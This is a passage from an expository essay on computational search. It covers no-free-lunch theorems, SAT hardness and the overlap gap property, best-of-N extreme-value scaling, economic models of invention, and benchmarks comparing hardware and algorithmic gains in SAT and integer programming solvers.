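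Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, and counted about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges makes the same objection to this count, that almost all of these situations are nonsense that no reasonable program would produce. The objection answers the count, but van Rooij and colleagues also gave a complexity proof. That proof allows for arbitrary patterns of behaviour, so it may not apply to the more regular patterns that people show.

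### The no-free-lunch theorem

If structure is what makes search possible, a method that assumes no structure should gain nothing over blind guessing. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a precise version of this. They consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f is any way of assigning a score to each candidate. A search method chooses each new candidate using only the candidates it has already tried and their scores. For any two methods a and b, and any sequence of m scores, the theorem states that

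Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b),

where P is the probability of seeing those scores in that order, and each sum runs over every possible problem f. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, every method therefore performs the same, including random guessing and even a method that deliberately moves towards worse scores.

Suppose three candidates can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. If the first candidate scores 1, four problems remain possible. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does the third, so the first trial gives the searcher no reason to prefer either one.

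The theorem counts only the number of new candidates tried, not the time each one takes. If all problems really were equally likely, speed would be the only advantage a searcher could have, as Newell and Simon had observed of solutions scattered at random. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that score partial solutions. Wolpert and Macready give the example of branch and bound, which the Waterloo team used to prove the Korean tour optimal.

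*On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, restates a later theorem by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley. The theorem says that the no-free-lunch result holds for a set of problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reassigning any problem's scores among the candidates in any way gives another problem in the set. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* adds the condition that every problem in the set must be equally likely.

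The panel with the lamp meets the condition because each possible correct setting gives one problem, and rearranging the scores only moves the correct setting somewhere else. No search method can therefore beat another on average, as long as neither repeats a trial. The panel with the counter doesn't meet the condition. Flipping one switch always changes the count by exactly 1, but a random rearrangement could put a setting that scores 0 next to one that scores 100, which would be a problem outside the original set.

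Igel and Toussaint show that very few sets of problems are closed under permutation. For problems that assign 0 or 1 to each of the eight settings of three switches, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷. Those few sets might still be the ones people care about, so Igel and Toussaint also prove that a set can't be closed if none of its problems has the largest possible jump between neighbouring candidates, or if none has the largest possible number of local optima (candidates better than all their neighbours). They expect most practical problems to satisfy at least one of these conditions.

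Another reason to expect structure is that people can describe the problems they want to solve. Describing a problem that assigned unrelated scores to all the settings of 100 switches would take a table of 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive* (2023) explains that almost all long strings of bits have no description much shorter than themselves, and argues that real learning problems share much structure that suits neural networks. But a problem with a short description isn't always easy to search. A cipher has a short description, yet its key can be hard to find. And when the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, it follows only that some methods beat others, perhaps by very little.

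### Equal size, unequal difficulty

Random 3-SAT problems are useful for studying difficulty because researchers can change how hard they are without changing the size of the space. Each condition names three of the N yes-or-no variables and a value for each, and at least one of the three must match. The number of candidates is always 2ᴺ, however many conditions there are. Gamarnik (2021) reports in *The Overlap Gap Property* that almost every large problem has a solution when there are fewer than about 4.26 conditions per variable, and almost none does when there are more. In experiments in the 1990s, running times rose steeply near this threshold and were lower on both sides.

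Problems with few conditions have many solutions. A problem with 100 variables and 200 conditions has about 3 × 10¹⁸ on average, so a program that sets the variables one at a time rarely makes a serious mistake. With very many conditions, a wrong choice leads to a contradiction almost immediately, so the program can abandon the whole branch. Near the threshold, solutions are scarce and contradictions tend to appear only after the program has set many variables.

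Researchers first suspected that the difficulty came from the threshold where solutions run out. Gamarnik argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because when each condition names many variables, the known fast methods fail well before that threshold. With K variables per condition, solutions almost certainly exist up to about 2ᴷ × ln 2 conditions per variable, but the known fast methods stop finding them at about (2ᴷ/K) × ln K. For K = 20, these limits are about 727,000 and 157,000 conditions per variable.

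Problems from industry can have many more variables and still be easier. One explanation is that they contain backdoors, a term Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced in 2003 for small sets of variables that make the rest of a problem easy once a program has set them correctly. They reported a logistics problem with 6,783 variables and a backdoor of 12. Those 12 variables have 4,096 possible settings, while the number of settings for all 6,783 is more than 2,000 digits long.

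A program still has to find the backdoor, and there are around 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783. Instead of checking them all, solvers tend to pick variables whose values force many others, and they restart with different choices when a run goes badly. A problem with a known backdoor of B variables takes about 2ᴮ rounds of easy work, so a computer a million times faster can handle a backdoor with about 20 more variables in the same time, and the total number of variables may grow by much more. In random 3-SAT near the threshold, the smallest backdoors researchers have found contain a sizeable share of all the variables, so they help much less.

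### When improvements lead the wrong way

A landscape is deceptive if small improvements lead away from the best candidate. Suppose the counter on the 100-switch panel shows the number of wrong switches, except that the fully correct setting scores 101. A searcher who keeps every flip that raises the score will almost certainly finish with all 100 switches wrong, and a faster machine would only get there sooner. The score still carries information, though. A searcher who suspected the score was misleading could flip every switch from there and find the correct setting on the next trial.

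More realistic traps affect one part of a problem at a time. Suppose the panel is divided into 20 blocks of five switches. A fully correct block earns 5 points, and any other block earns one point less than its number of wrong switches. From a random starting position, flipping one switch at a time and keeping improvements gets any given block right with probability 1/16. It gets all 20 right with probability 1/16²⁰, so it would need about 10²⁴ fresh starts. Someone who knew which switches formed each block could try all 32 settings of each one and finish within 640 trials. That difference is far larger than any plausible difference in computing speed.

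### Solutions in separate clusters

Some landscapes are hard for much broader classes of methods to search. Gamarnik gives the example of a club with N members in which any two people know each other with probability one half. The task is to find the largest group who all know one another. In a very large club, this group has about 2 log₂ N members. A simple method adds one person at a time, choosing anyone who knows everybody already in the group, and gets stuck at about half that size. In 1976 Richard Karp challenged researchers to find a fast method that does better, and nobody has found one.

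Gamarnik's formulas imply that in a very large club, any two groups of 86% of the maximum size share either less than about 47% of their members or more than about 69%. This is an example of the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if any two solutions close enough to the best are either at most a distance ν₁ apart or at least a larger distance ν₂ apart. Good solutions therefore form separate clusters.

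The gap rules out stable methods, whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little. The proof starts with one club and goes through the pairs of members one at a time, deciding again at random whether each pair know each other, until every pair has been changed or confirmed. At every stage, we run the method and count how many members its answer shares with its first answer. Because the method is stable, this overlap changes only in small steps. The final club is unrelated to the first, so any large group in it shares few members with the first answer. The overlap must therefore pass through the middle range at some stage. But the gap also applies to groups from different stages, so no two large groups can have that overlap, and the method must have failed to find a large group at least once.

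The gap in distances between pairs of solutions begins only at about 85% of the maximum size, while known methods stop at 50%. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) explains this kind of shortfall. A pairwise gap requires that no two solutions lie a medium distance apart, but search seems to become hard once such pairs are rare. Researchers get closer to the apparent limit by ruling out certain arrangements of several solutions. Gamarnik reports that for a closely related problem, finding large groups of mutual strangers in a sparse network, such arguments reach down to 50%.

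Many standard methods are stable. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) lists local algorithms, which decide about each item based on its surroundings, along with message-passing methods and some kinds of simple circuit. Gamarnik adds a leading quantum optimisation method, and *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness for the Quantum Hypergraph* (2026) extends the gap to a quantum optimisation problem. But the 2025 paper points out that the simple method of adding one person at a time isn't stable, so a proof about stable methods doesn't cover every natural approach.

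*Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2025) strengthened these results for methods that calculate each part of the answer with a polynomial in the input data. The degree of a polynomial limits how many pieces of data it can multiply together. Earlier proofs did not rule out that such methods succeed fairly often. Huang and Sellke proved that, for random SAT problems and several others in their hard ranges, the chance of success falls towards zero as N grows, if the degree grows more slowly than N.

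Researchers often treat polynomials of degree D as a stand-in for all methods that take about e^D steps. On that assumption, these problems need exponential time and no method is much better than exhaustive search, so a faster machine would add only a fixed number of variables to the largest problem it could solve. Huang and Sellke present this as evidence, not proof, because the assumption is false in some cases.

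One exception is XOR-SAT, in which each condition specifies whether an even or an odd number of its variables are switched on. Its solutions also form separate clusters, but each condition is an equation, so a computer can solve the problem in about N³ steps by eliminating variables one at a time, as students do with simultaneous equations. Most researchers had treated this as a special case that depended on algebra.

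Li and Schramm (2024) found an exception that is harder to dismiss. In *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, they proved that finding the shortest path in a random network has this property, meaning that two nearly shortest paths between the same points are either identical or share almost no links. A stable method, whose answer changes only slightly when the network does, can't reliably find these paths. Dijkstra's method finds the shortest path quickly because it isn't stable, so a small change in the network can switch it to a completely different path. Li and Schramm warn against treating the gap as evidence that a problem is hard for every method.

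Huang and Sellke suggest telling the cases apart by p, the chance that a random instance lacks the gap. As the instances grow, p shrinks very slowly in shortest path problems but exponentially in many of the problems that seem truly hard. They propose that the running time may have to grow as some power of 1/p, but only as a rule of thumb, because XOR-SAT is an exception to this rule too.

*Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) says that the gap's general role in hardness is still undetermined, though the gap does rule out many specific kinds of method. The symmetric binary perceptron is the problem of choosing N weights, each +1 or −1, that pass a set of random tests. Gamarnik notes that almost every solution is isolated from all the others, yet fast methods seem to find solutions when there are few tests.

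The methods probably find unusual solutions. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) describes a conjecture that the methods succeed by reaching rare regions where solutions are densely packed. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) supports part of this explanation with a proof that doesn't use the overlap gap. If the conjecture is right, even an accurate description of the typical solution can make a problem look harder than it is.

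The choice of search space also matters. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (Koehler and Shin, 2025) compares two ways of looking for a shortest path in a random network. The first searches the paths between two points, where barriers separate the good candidates and local search fails. The second searches trees, each of which contains a path from the starting point to every other point, and tries to minimize the total length of those paths. Koehler and Shin found no such barriers among the trees. In a network of 20 points with a link between every pair, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ paths between two given points and 2.6 × 10²³ trees, about 15 million times as many.

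## How much better is the best find when more candidates are tried?

Many searchers need only something better than what they already have, not the single right answer. A drug company wants a more effective molecule, and a programmer may have a language model write many answers to a question and keep the best. In the simplest model of such a search, the searcher draws N candidates at random, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. A searcher k times as fast draws kN candidates in the same time, so its advantage is the difference between the highest score among kN candidates and the highest among N.

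### How the best of N grows

Let F̄(x) be the chance that a single candidate scores above x. Among N independent candidates, about N × F̄(x) score above x. The best score therefore tends to lie near the level that only one candidate in N exceeds, where

F̄(x) = 1/N.

Jones (2022) proves a precise version of this in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. For any continuous distribution of scores, as N grows, the probability distribution of N × F̄(best) approaches a fixed one with mean 1. The growth of the best score then depends only on how quickly F̄ falls in the upper tail of the score distribution.

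Solving the equation for three common distributions gives three very different answers:

- Under an exponential distribution with an average of 1, F̄(x) = e^(−x), so the best is about ln N.
- Under a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, F̄(x) falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the best is about √(2 ln N).
- Under a Pareto distribution with exponent a and a lowest score of 1, F̄(x) = x^(−a), so the best is about N^(1/a).

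The exact averages differ somewhat from these formulas. For the best of 1,000 draws from the bell curve, √(2 ln N) gives 3.7, but the true average is 3.2. Under the Pareto distribution with a = 2, occasional very high draws raise the average best draw to about 77% above N^(1/a).

| Candidates tried | Bell curve | Exponential | Pareto, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,772 |
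| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 21.3 | 56,050 |

Under the bell curve, the first thousand-fold speed-up adds 1.6 standard deviations to the best find, and the second adds only 1.2. Under the exponential, each adds 6.9 standard deviations. Under the Pareto distribution, each multiplies the best find by about 32.

Some scores also have a ceiling. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of N candidates averages N/(N + 1), so the best of 1,000 averages 0.999 and extra speed can add at most 0.001. Route problems are similar once a good heuristic has found a short route. Helsgaun's tour of 1.9 million cities is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, so no computer, however fast, could shorten it by more than that.

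### How often the faster searcher wins

When two searchers draw from the same distribution, every candidate is equally likely to be the best overall. A searcher that tries k times as many candidates as its rival therefore finds the best one with probability k/(k + 1). If it tries a thousand times as many, the rival finds the best candidate only about once in a thousand searches. These odds are the same for any distribution, and the tail affects only how much better one searcher's best candidate is than the other's.

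The same reasoning shows why improvements become rare. Jones uses the example of daily temperatures in Palo Alto. If the days are independent and the climate is stable, the chance that the latest of K days sets a record is 1/K. Adding up these chances gives an average of 7.5 records in the first 1,000 draws and 14.4 in the first million. A thousand-fold speed-up therefore adds about seven records under any continuous distribution, but the size of each improvement depends on the distribution. Under the exponential, each new record beats the old one by 1 on average. Under the bell curve, the improvements shrink. Under the Pareto distribution with a = 2, a record typically multiplies the previous best by about 1.65, so 6.9 records multiply the best find by about 32.

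Luck also matters more when the tail is heavy. In four out of five attempts, the best of 1,000 draws from the bell curve lies between 2.8 and 3.7. For the Pareto distribution, the corresponding range is 21 to 97, so a lucky search on a slower computer can find something better than a faster computer usually does.

### What makes a tail thin or heavy

Quality tends to follow a bell curve when it is the sum of many small, independent contributions. One example is the panel of 100 switches from the previous section, with each setting scored by its number of correct switches. Random settings average 50 correct, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 1,000 has about 66 correct, the best of a million about 74, and the best of a billion 79 or 80.

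If the contributions multiply instead, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, and quality itself has a heavier tail. For example, in a process where each of many stages passes on some fraction of what it receives, improving one stage is worth more when the others also work well. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, going from 1,000 candidates to a million multiplies the typical best by about five, and going from a million to a billion multiplies it by 3.4.

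Pareto tails often arise when success leads to further growth. Jones notes that economists usually derive the Pareto distributions of city sizes, firm sizes, incomes and wealth from a growth process rather than simply assuming them. The sales of inventions might therefore have a heavy tail even if their technical performance does not.

The answer can depend heavily on how quality is measured. Suppose a design's technical score x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and its value to the user is e^(x/2). The value then follows a Pareto distribution with a = 2. A thousand-fold speed-up adds 6.9 to the best design's score and multiplies its value by 32.

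Theory can suggest a shape for the tail, but only measurements can establish it in a particular field. Those measurements are hard to extrapolate, because a chemist who has tested 1,000 molecules knows little about the best one in a million. Physical limits may also cut off a tail that looks heavy in a small sample. A solar cell, for instance, cannot convert more than 100% of the light that reaches it into electricity.

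### Invention as a search for the best recipe

Economists have used this kind of model to explain why technology keeps improving. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder develops new varieties by crossing existing ones. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that it soon stops being a constraint. The paper's main theme is that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than by the number of potential ideas. In this model, the size of the space means that a faster searcher will not run out of things to try, whereas the argument that vast spaces defeat fast searchers treats size as an obstacle.

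Having many candidates to try doesn't guarantee that many are good. Jones tells of an early seminar where Paul Romer, another growth economist, presented calculations like these. George Akerlof is said to have replied that most of the combinations must be like "chicken ice cream".

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw production techniques at random, industry uses the best one found so far, and only a technique that beats it earns a patent. After K draws, the next one has about a 1/K chance of beating the best so far. If the number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, the falling chance of success cancels the rising effort, and the number of patents per year stays the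 same.

A constant number of patents per year produces steady growth only if each patent raises productivity by a similar percentage, which requires a Pareto tail. Productivity then grows at 1/a times the growth rate of K, where K is the total number of draws and a is the tail's exponent. If K rises by 4% a year and a = 2, productivity rises by 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in K would add a constant amount to productivity each year, so its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

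Jones found a way to get steady growth without a Pareto tail. Suppose that each recipe either includes or leaves out each of n ingredients, so there are 2ⁿ recipes, and that researchers know the quality of all of them. With an exponential tail, the best recipe has a quality of about

ln(2ⁿ) = n × ln 2 ≈ 0.69n.

The best recipe therefore improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. If quality follows a bell curve, it grows by 1% a year instead. Some other thin-tailed distributions don't give steady growth. If the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, the growth rate keeps rising, and if the tail is much thinner than a bell curve's, the rate can fall towards zero.

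Jones's result doesn't mean that a faster machine would produce the same growth. With 100 ingredients, the best recipe scores about 69. Doubling that score takes 200 ingredients, which requires evaluating about 10³⁰ times as many recipes. By the log k / log b rule, a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more ingredients in the same time, which would raise the score by 10%.

One of Jones's answers to the objection that nobody could evaluate so many recipes is that researchers can dismiss bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters do with most lines of play. A researcher who rejects chicken ice cream without tasting it is using a heuristic. If researchers handle most combinations this way, the growth in the model depends on their judgement at least as much as on their speed.

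Jones also tests the two models against patent records. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of patents, while Jones's implies a rising one, because thin tails make each improvement small. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain part of that increase, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and are related to later ones. Their annual number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980.

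This evidence favours thin tails for the economy as a whole, but only indirectly, because it is based on the number of improvements and not their size. Jones also acknowledges that none of the available measures is perfect. The evidence doesn't show how heavy the tail is in any single field, so drug discovery could have a heavy tail while engine design has a thin one.

### Predicting which candidates to test

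Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, object that Jones's model depends on researchers evaluating every combination. In their own model, an AI system, or a scientist using intuition, first estimates each combination's chance of success. The researcher then tests the combinations from most to least promising, and stops at the first success or when the next combination's chance of success no longer justifies the cost of a test.

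Suppose a successful drug is worth $100 million to a company and each test costs $1 million, so a test is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 1%. If every molecule has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the company should test none of them. Now suppose a better predictor identifies 100 molecules with a 2% chance each, and their outcomes are independent. If the company tests them one at a time and stops at the first success, it has an 87% chance of finding a drug and will run about 43 tests on average. Better prediction can raise the number of candidates worth testing, as it does here, or lower it by ruling some out.

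A later, simpler model by the same economists (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, in *AI in Science*) assumes that exactly one design in a vast space works. An AI system proposes designs, and each proposal has a probability γ of being the right one, so the search takes about 1/γ tests. If there are a trillion designs and γ is 1 in 1,000, the search takes about 1,000 tests, compared with about 500 billion if designs are tried in random order. The formula doesn't include the size of the space, though a larger space may make a high γ harder to achieve.

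The model takes γ as given, so it can't show how good a predictor AI could provide. Agrawal and colleagues cite three conditions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given for problems that suit AI: a space too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data to train on. The problem AlphaFold 2 addressed met all three, but a new field may have little data.

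Errors in the predictor also limit what extra computing speed can achieve. Suppose true quality and predicted quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. If quality is measured in standard deviations above the mean, the candidate with the highest prediction has an average true quality r times that of the best of N candidates tested without error. If r is 0.5, the top prediction among a million candidates has an average true quality of 2.4, about the same as the best of 80 candidates tested without error. A computer a thousand times faster could screen a billion candidates and raise the average to 3.0. Improving the predictor to an r of 0.63 would gain as much with the original million.

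### Learning from earlier trials

The best-of-N model's main weakness is that it treats every draw as independent, while real searchers learn from what they have already tried. On the panel of switches, the best of a billion random settings has about 80 correct, but changing one switch at a time gets all 100 right after about 450 trials. The model is accurate for random guessing, but its estimates are far too low for what a searcher can do when similar candidates have similar scores.

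The model can also be too optimistic when candidates are similar. A million candidates made up of 1,000 groups of near-copies offer little more variety than 1,000 independent draws. Jones leaves correlated recipes for future work, but suggests that his result would probably still hold if the correlation fell quickly as recipes became less similar.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that candidates are related, because otherwise past results would not help predict new ones. In an extension of their 2023 model, a researcher may test a candidate that is unlikely to succeed in order to improve later predictions. *AI in Science* also quotes Herbert Simon, who extended his view of heuristics to scientists and thought it rational for them to narrow the search even if this might exclude some good solutions.

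Learning also affects which kind of speed is most useful. Independent draws can all run in parallel, but a searcher that learns needs the result of one trial before choosing the next. Agrawal and colleagues find a similar trade-off in laboratories. Testing candidates one at a time saves money because the researcher can stop at the first success. Testing them together saves time, but less so when each test is quick, so faster tests favour working in sequence.

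## Have faster machines or better methods done more for hard optimisation problems?

Researchers can directly compare the effects of faster machines and better methods by running old optimisation programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. They have done this for integer programming and satisfiability, two large families of NP-hard problems. In both, better methods have contributed at least as much as faster machines, mostly by ruling out candidates without checking them.

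### Ruling out loads without trying them

In an integer programming problem, the solver chooses numbers, at least some of them whole, to make a total as large or as small as possible within certain limits. Suppose a lorry can carry 10 tonnes and its owner wants the most valuable load from four crates:

| Crate | Weight | Value | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 tonnes | £3,000 | £1,000 |
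| B | 4 tonnes | £3,600 | £900 |
| C | 5 tonnes | £4,000 | £800 |
| D | 3 tonnes | £2,100 | £700 |

The solver first relaxes the problem by allowing fractions of crates. It can then easily find the best load by filling the lorry with the crates that have the highest value per tonne first. This load consists of A, B and three-fifths of C and is worth £9,000, so no load of whole crates can be worth more.

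Only C is fractional, so the solver divides the possible loads into those without C and those with it. Without C, the best relaxed load is A, B and D, which is worth £8,700 and contains no fractions, so it is a real load. With C, the best relaxed load also contains A and half of B, and is worth £8,800. A real load with C might still beat £8,700, so the solver divides this group again, into loads without B and loads with it. Those without B can be worth at most £8,400, and those with B at most £8,600. Both limits are below £8,700, so the solver can discard both groups, which proves that A, B and D is the best load.

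This method is called branch and bound, and Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published it in 1960. The example required solving five relaxed problems, a small saving over checking all 16 possible loads. If the owner had 26 more crates, all worth less than £700 a tonne, there would be about a billion possible loads. The same five calculations would still find the best one, because none of the extra crates would be included in any of the relaxed loads.

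A cutting plane can shorten the search further. Crates A, B and C weigh 12 tonnes together, so every real load contains at most two of them, but the first relaxed load contains 2.6. If the solver adds the rule "at most two of A, B and C", the best relaxed load becomes A, B and D, and no division is necessary.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) compares two versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a supply-chain problem. The 1997 version worked through 489,870 subproblems in just under an hour. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and found the same optimum in 0.63 seconds, after 12 subproblems. A faster computer could explain part of the time saved, but not the drop in the number of subproblems.

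In another of Bixby's examples, speed makes no difference. The task is to maximise x + y, where x and y are whole numbers, positive or negative, and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. The answer is 0, because x + y is a whole number no greater than ½. Branch and bound alone never finishes, because x can rise while y falls, so some group of candidates always has a relaxed optimum of ½. Dividing the constraint by 2 and rounding the limit down gives x + y ≤ 0, which solves the problem immediately. A customer's model with 51 variables had a similar flaw, and after 32 million subproblems the solver had improved neither its solution nor its bound.

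### Learning from contradictions

Satisfiability solvers of the early 1990s set one variable at a time and worked out the consequences. When they reached a contradiction, they reversed the most recent choice. This could make them repeat the same mistake many times.

Suppose that four of a problem's conditions are:

- If p and q are both on, r must be on.
- If p and q are both on, r must be off.
- If p is on and q is off, s must be on.
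- If p is on and q is off, s must be off.

These conditions can't all hold if p is on. Suppose the solver turns p on, sets 20 unrelated variables and only then tries q. Both settings of q fail, so it reverses the last of the 20 choices and tries q again. It may go through all of the roughly one million settings of those 20 variables, reaching two contradictions each time, before it turns p off.

A clause-learning solver identifies which choices caused the first contradiction. It records a new condition, or clause, that p and q can't both be on, and jumps straight back to p. The new clause forces q off, which causes the second contradiction. By combining the reasons for both contradictions, the solver derives that p must be off, after reaching two contradictions instead of about two million.

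### The time leap challenge

Clause-learning solvers took over in the late 1990s and have improved since. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared that improvement with two decades of progress in hardware. Their old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one, from 2019, had Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 assorted problems from earlier competitions.

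| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average number solved | 53 | 80 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, average number solved | 94 | 191 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The two groups tied at 124 when every problem solved by at least one solver in a group counted towards that group's total. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

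The table also shows that the faster computer helped the new solvers more than the old ones. Moving to it let the old solvers finish 27 more problems on average and the new solvers 97 more. Adding the separate gains from hardware and software would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

Some solvers gained much more than others from twenty years of hardware progress. Grasp solved 76 problems instead of 73, while siege solved 93 instead of 37. MapleSat19, which had won a 2019 competition, solved only 77 problems on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

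All three old solvers already learned clauses, so the main comparison does not measure the effect of moving from plain backtracking to clause learning. Programs by computer scientist Donald Knuth, written in a uniform style without hardware tricks, help isolate that effect. On the 2019 computer, his plain backtracking solver finished 4 problems and his clause-learning solver finished 98. Simplifying each problem first with another program raised these numbers to 45 and 104, so clause learning was not the only method that mattered.

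Fichte and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for other problems or solvers. They avoided some newer problems that were too large for the old computer, and they tested only solvers that do one step at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of extra processor cores. The old solvers also ran with modern operating systems and compilers, which may have helped them.

### The integer programming record

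Integer programming has a longer record and much larger reported gains. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) describes a test of twelve successive versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on the same problems and the same computers. The gains from each version to the next multiply to a speed-up of more than 29,000 times. Gurobi, a rival solver, was about as fast as the last of these versions when it first appeared in 2009, and it became more than 20 times faster by 2013. Together, the two gains amount to a speed-up of about 580,000 times between 1991 and 2013 from software alone.

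Bertsimas and colleagues compare this with a hardware speed-up of about 320,000 times between 1993 and 2013, which makes the combined speed-up about 200 billion times. But the hardware figure is for the peak speed of supercomputers, which combine thousands of processors, and few people use supercomputers to solve integer programs.

Bixby, a co-founder of Gurobi, offers a comparison closer to an ordinary user's experience. He estimates that software became over 1.1 million times faster from 1991 to 2015, and that modern software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a modern machine. That implies hardware became a little under 3,000 times faster. In a 2017 version of the talk, he changed the figures to 1.3 million and 300, which imply a hardware gain of over 4,000. These estimates are rough, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a software gain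 of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015.

Some of the software gains came from applying older mathematics. Ralph Gomory developed cutting-plane algorithms in the 1950s, but according to Bixby, commercial solvers relied mainly on plain branch and bound until 1998. That year, a new version of CPLEX implemented a backlog of published theory.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found much smaller gains over a later period. They measured hardware progress by running unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop computer, which was about 20 times faster. They measured software progress by running solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the modern computer and using the fastest result from each generation. On the 105 integer programs that both generations could finish within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times faster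 on average. The combined speed-up was about 1,000-fold. The new solvers could use eight processor threads and the old ones only one, so the factor of 50 includes some benefit from parallel hardware.

Speed-ups varied widely around the average. One problem was solved 57 times faster with the new software and hardware, while another went from 32 hours to under 3 seconds, more than 43,000 times faster. For the second problem, the number of subproblems fell from 28,354 to one.

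The factor of 50 also leaves out every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish. For 149 of the 240 problems in a standard benchmark, no old solver finished within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these problems and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

Extra time would have helped the old solvers little. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so making those solvers 12 times faster would have brought only 14 more problems within a two-hour limit. This roughly matches the log k / log b rule for a method whose work grows exponentially. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster computation mainly reduces the time needed to solve problems that are already solvable, and that solving many more requires better algorithms.

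Massive computing does sometimes settle a problem. In slides about the same work, Koch and colleagues list two problems from a 2003 collection that were solved with supercomputers and one that was solved by reformulating it. For another problem, t1717, a run on 103,680 processor cores found better solutions but didn't prove any of them optimal, so the problem remained open.

### How the choice of problems affects the result

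The average speed-up measured on a set of problems depends heavily on how researchers count the ones the slower solver can't finish. In Koch and colleagues' benchmark, counting each unfinished run as ending at the time limit gives an average speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each unfinished run as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit raises the average to 8,125.

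The figure of 580,000 has a similar weakness. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, which found an average speed-up of 68, compared with more than 29,000 from multiplying the gains between versions. The 1991 version solved 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and the 2007 version solved 67%. The direct comparison probably understates the speed-up, because many of the runs that the old version couldn't finish might have taken years. But the multiplied figure may not describe the speed-up on any one problem, because the gains at each step may come from different problems.

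The results also depend on which problems are tested. Bixby's tests began with a library of 2,791 real problems and removed 559 that were easy, along with duplicates and a few others. Removing easy problems raises the average, because a problem that already took a second has little room to improve. The benchmark used by Koch and colleagues includes only problems that at least one modern solver could finish within four hours, so it can't be used to measure how often old and new solvers both fail. Developers had also tuned their recent solvers on those problems.

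*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed the earlier benchmark and had an incentive to show large progress. It adds that the time limit probably biased the result the other way, by making old solvers look better than they were.

Integer programming may also be an unusually favourable example. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* notes that it attracted attention because it had improved so much, and that progress on other optimisation problems has been less consistent. There is therefore strong evidence that better methods can contribute far more than faster hardware, but weaker evidence about how often they do.

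### Finding good routes and proving them best

The travelling salesman problem has records both for finding short tours and for proving tours optimal. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used linear programming and cutting planes to prove a 42-city tour optimal. Later records listed by the University of Waterloo include 318 cities in 1980, 2,392 in 1987, 13,509 in 1998 and 85,900 in 2006. If an exhaustive search could handle 42 cities, running it a trillion times faster would add only seven more.

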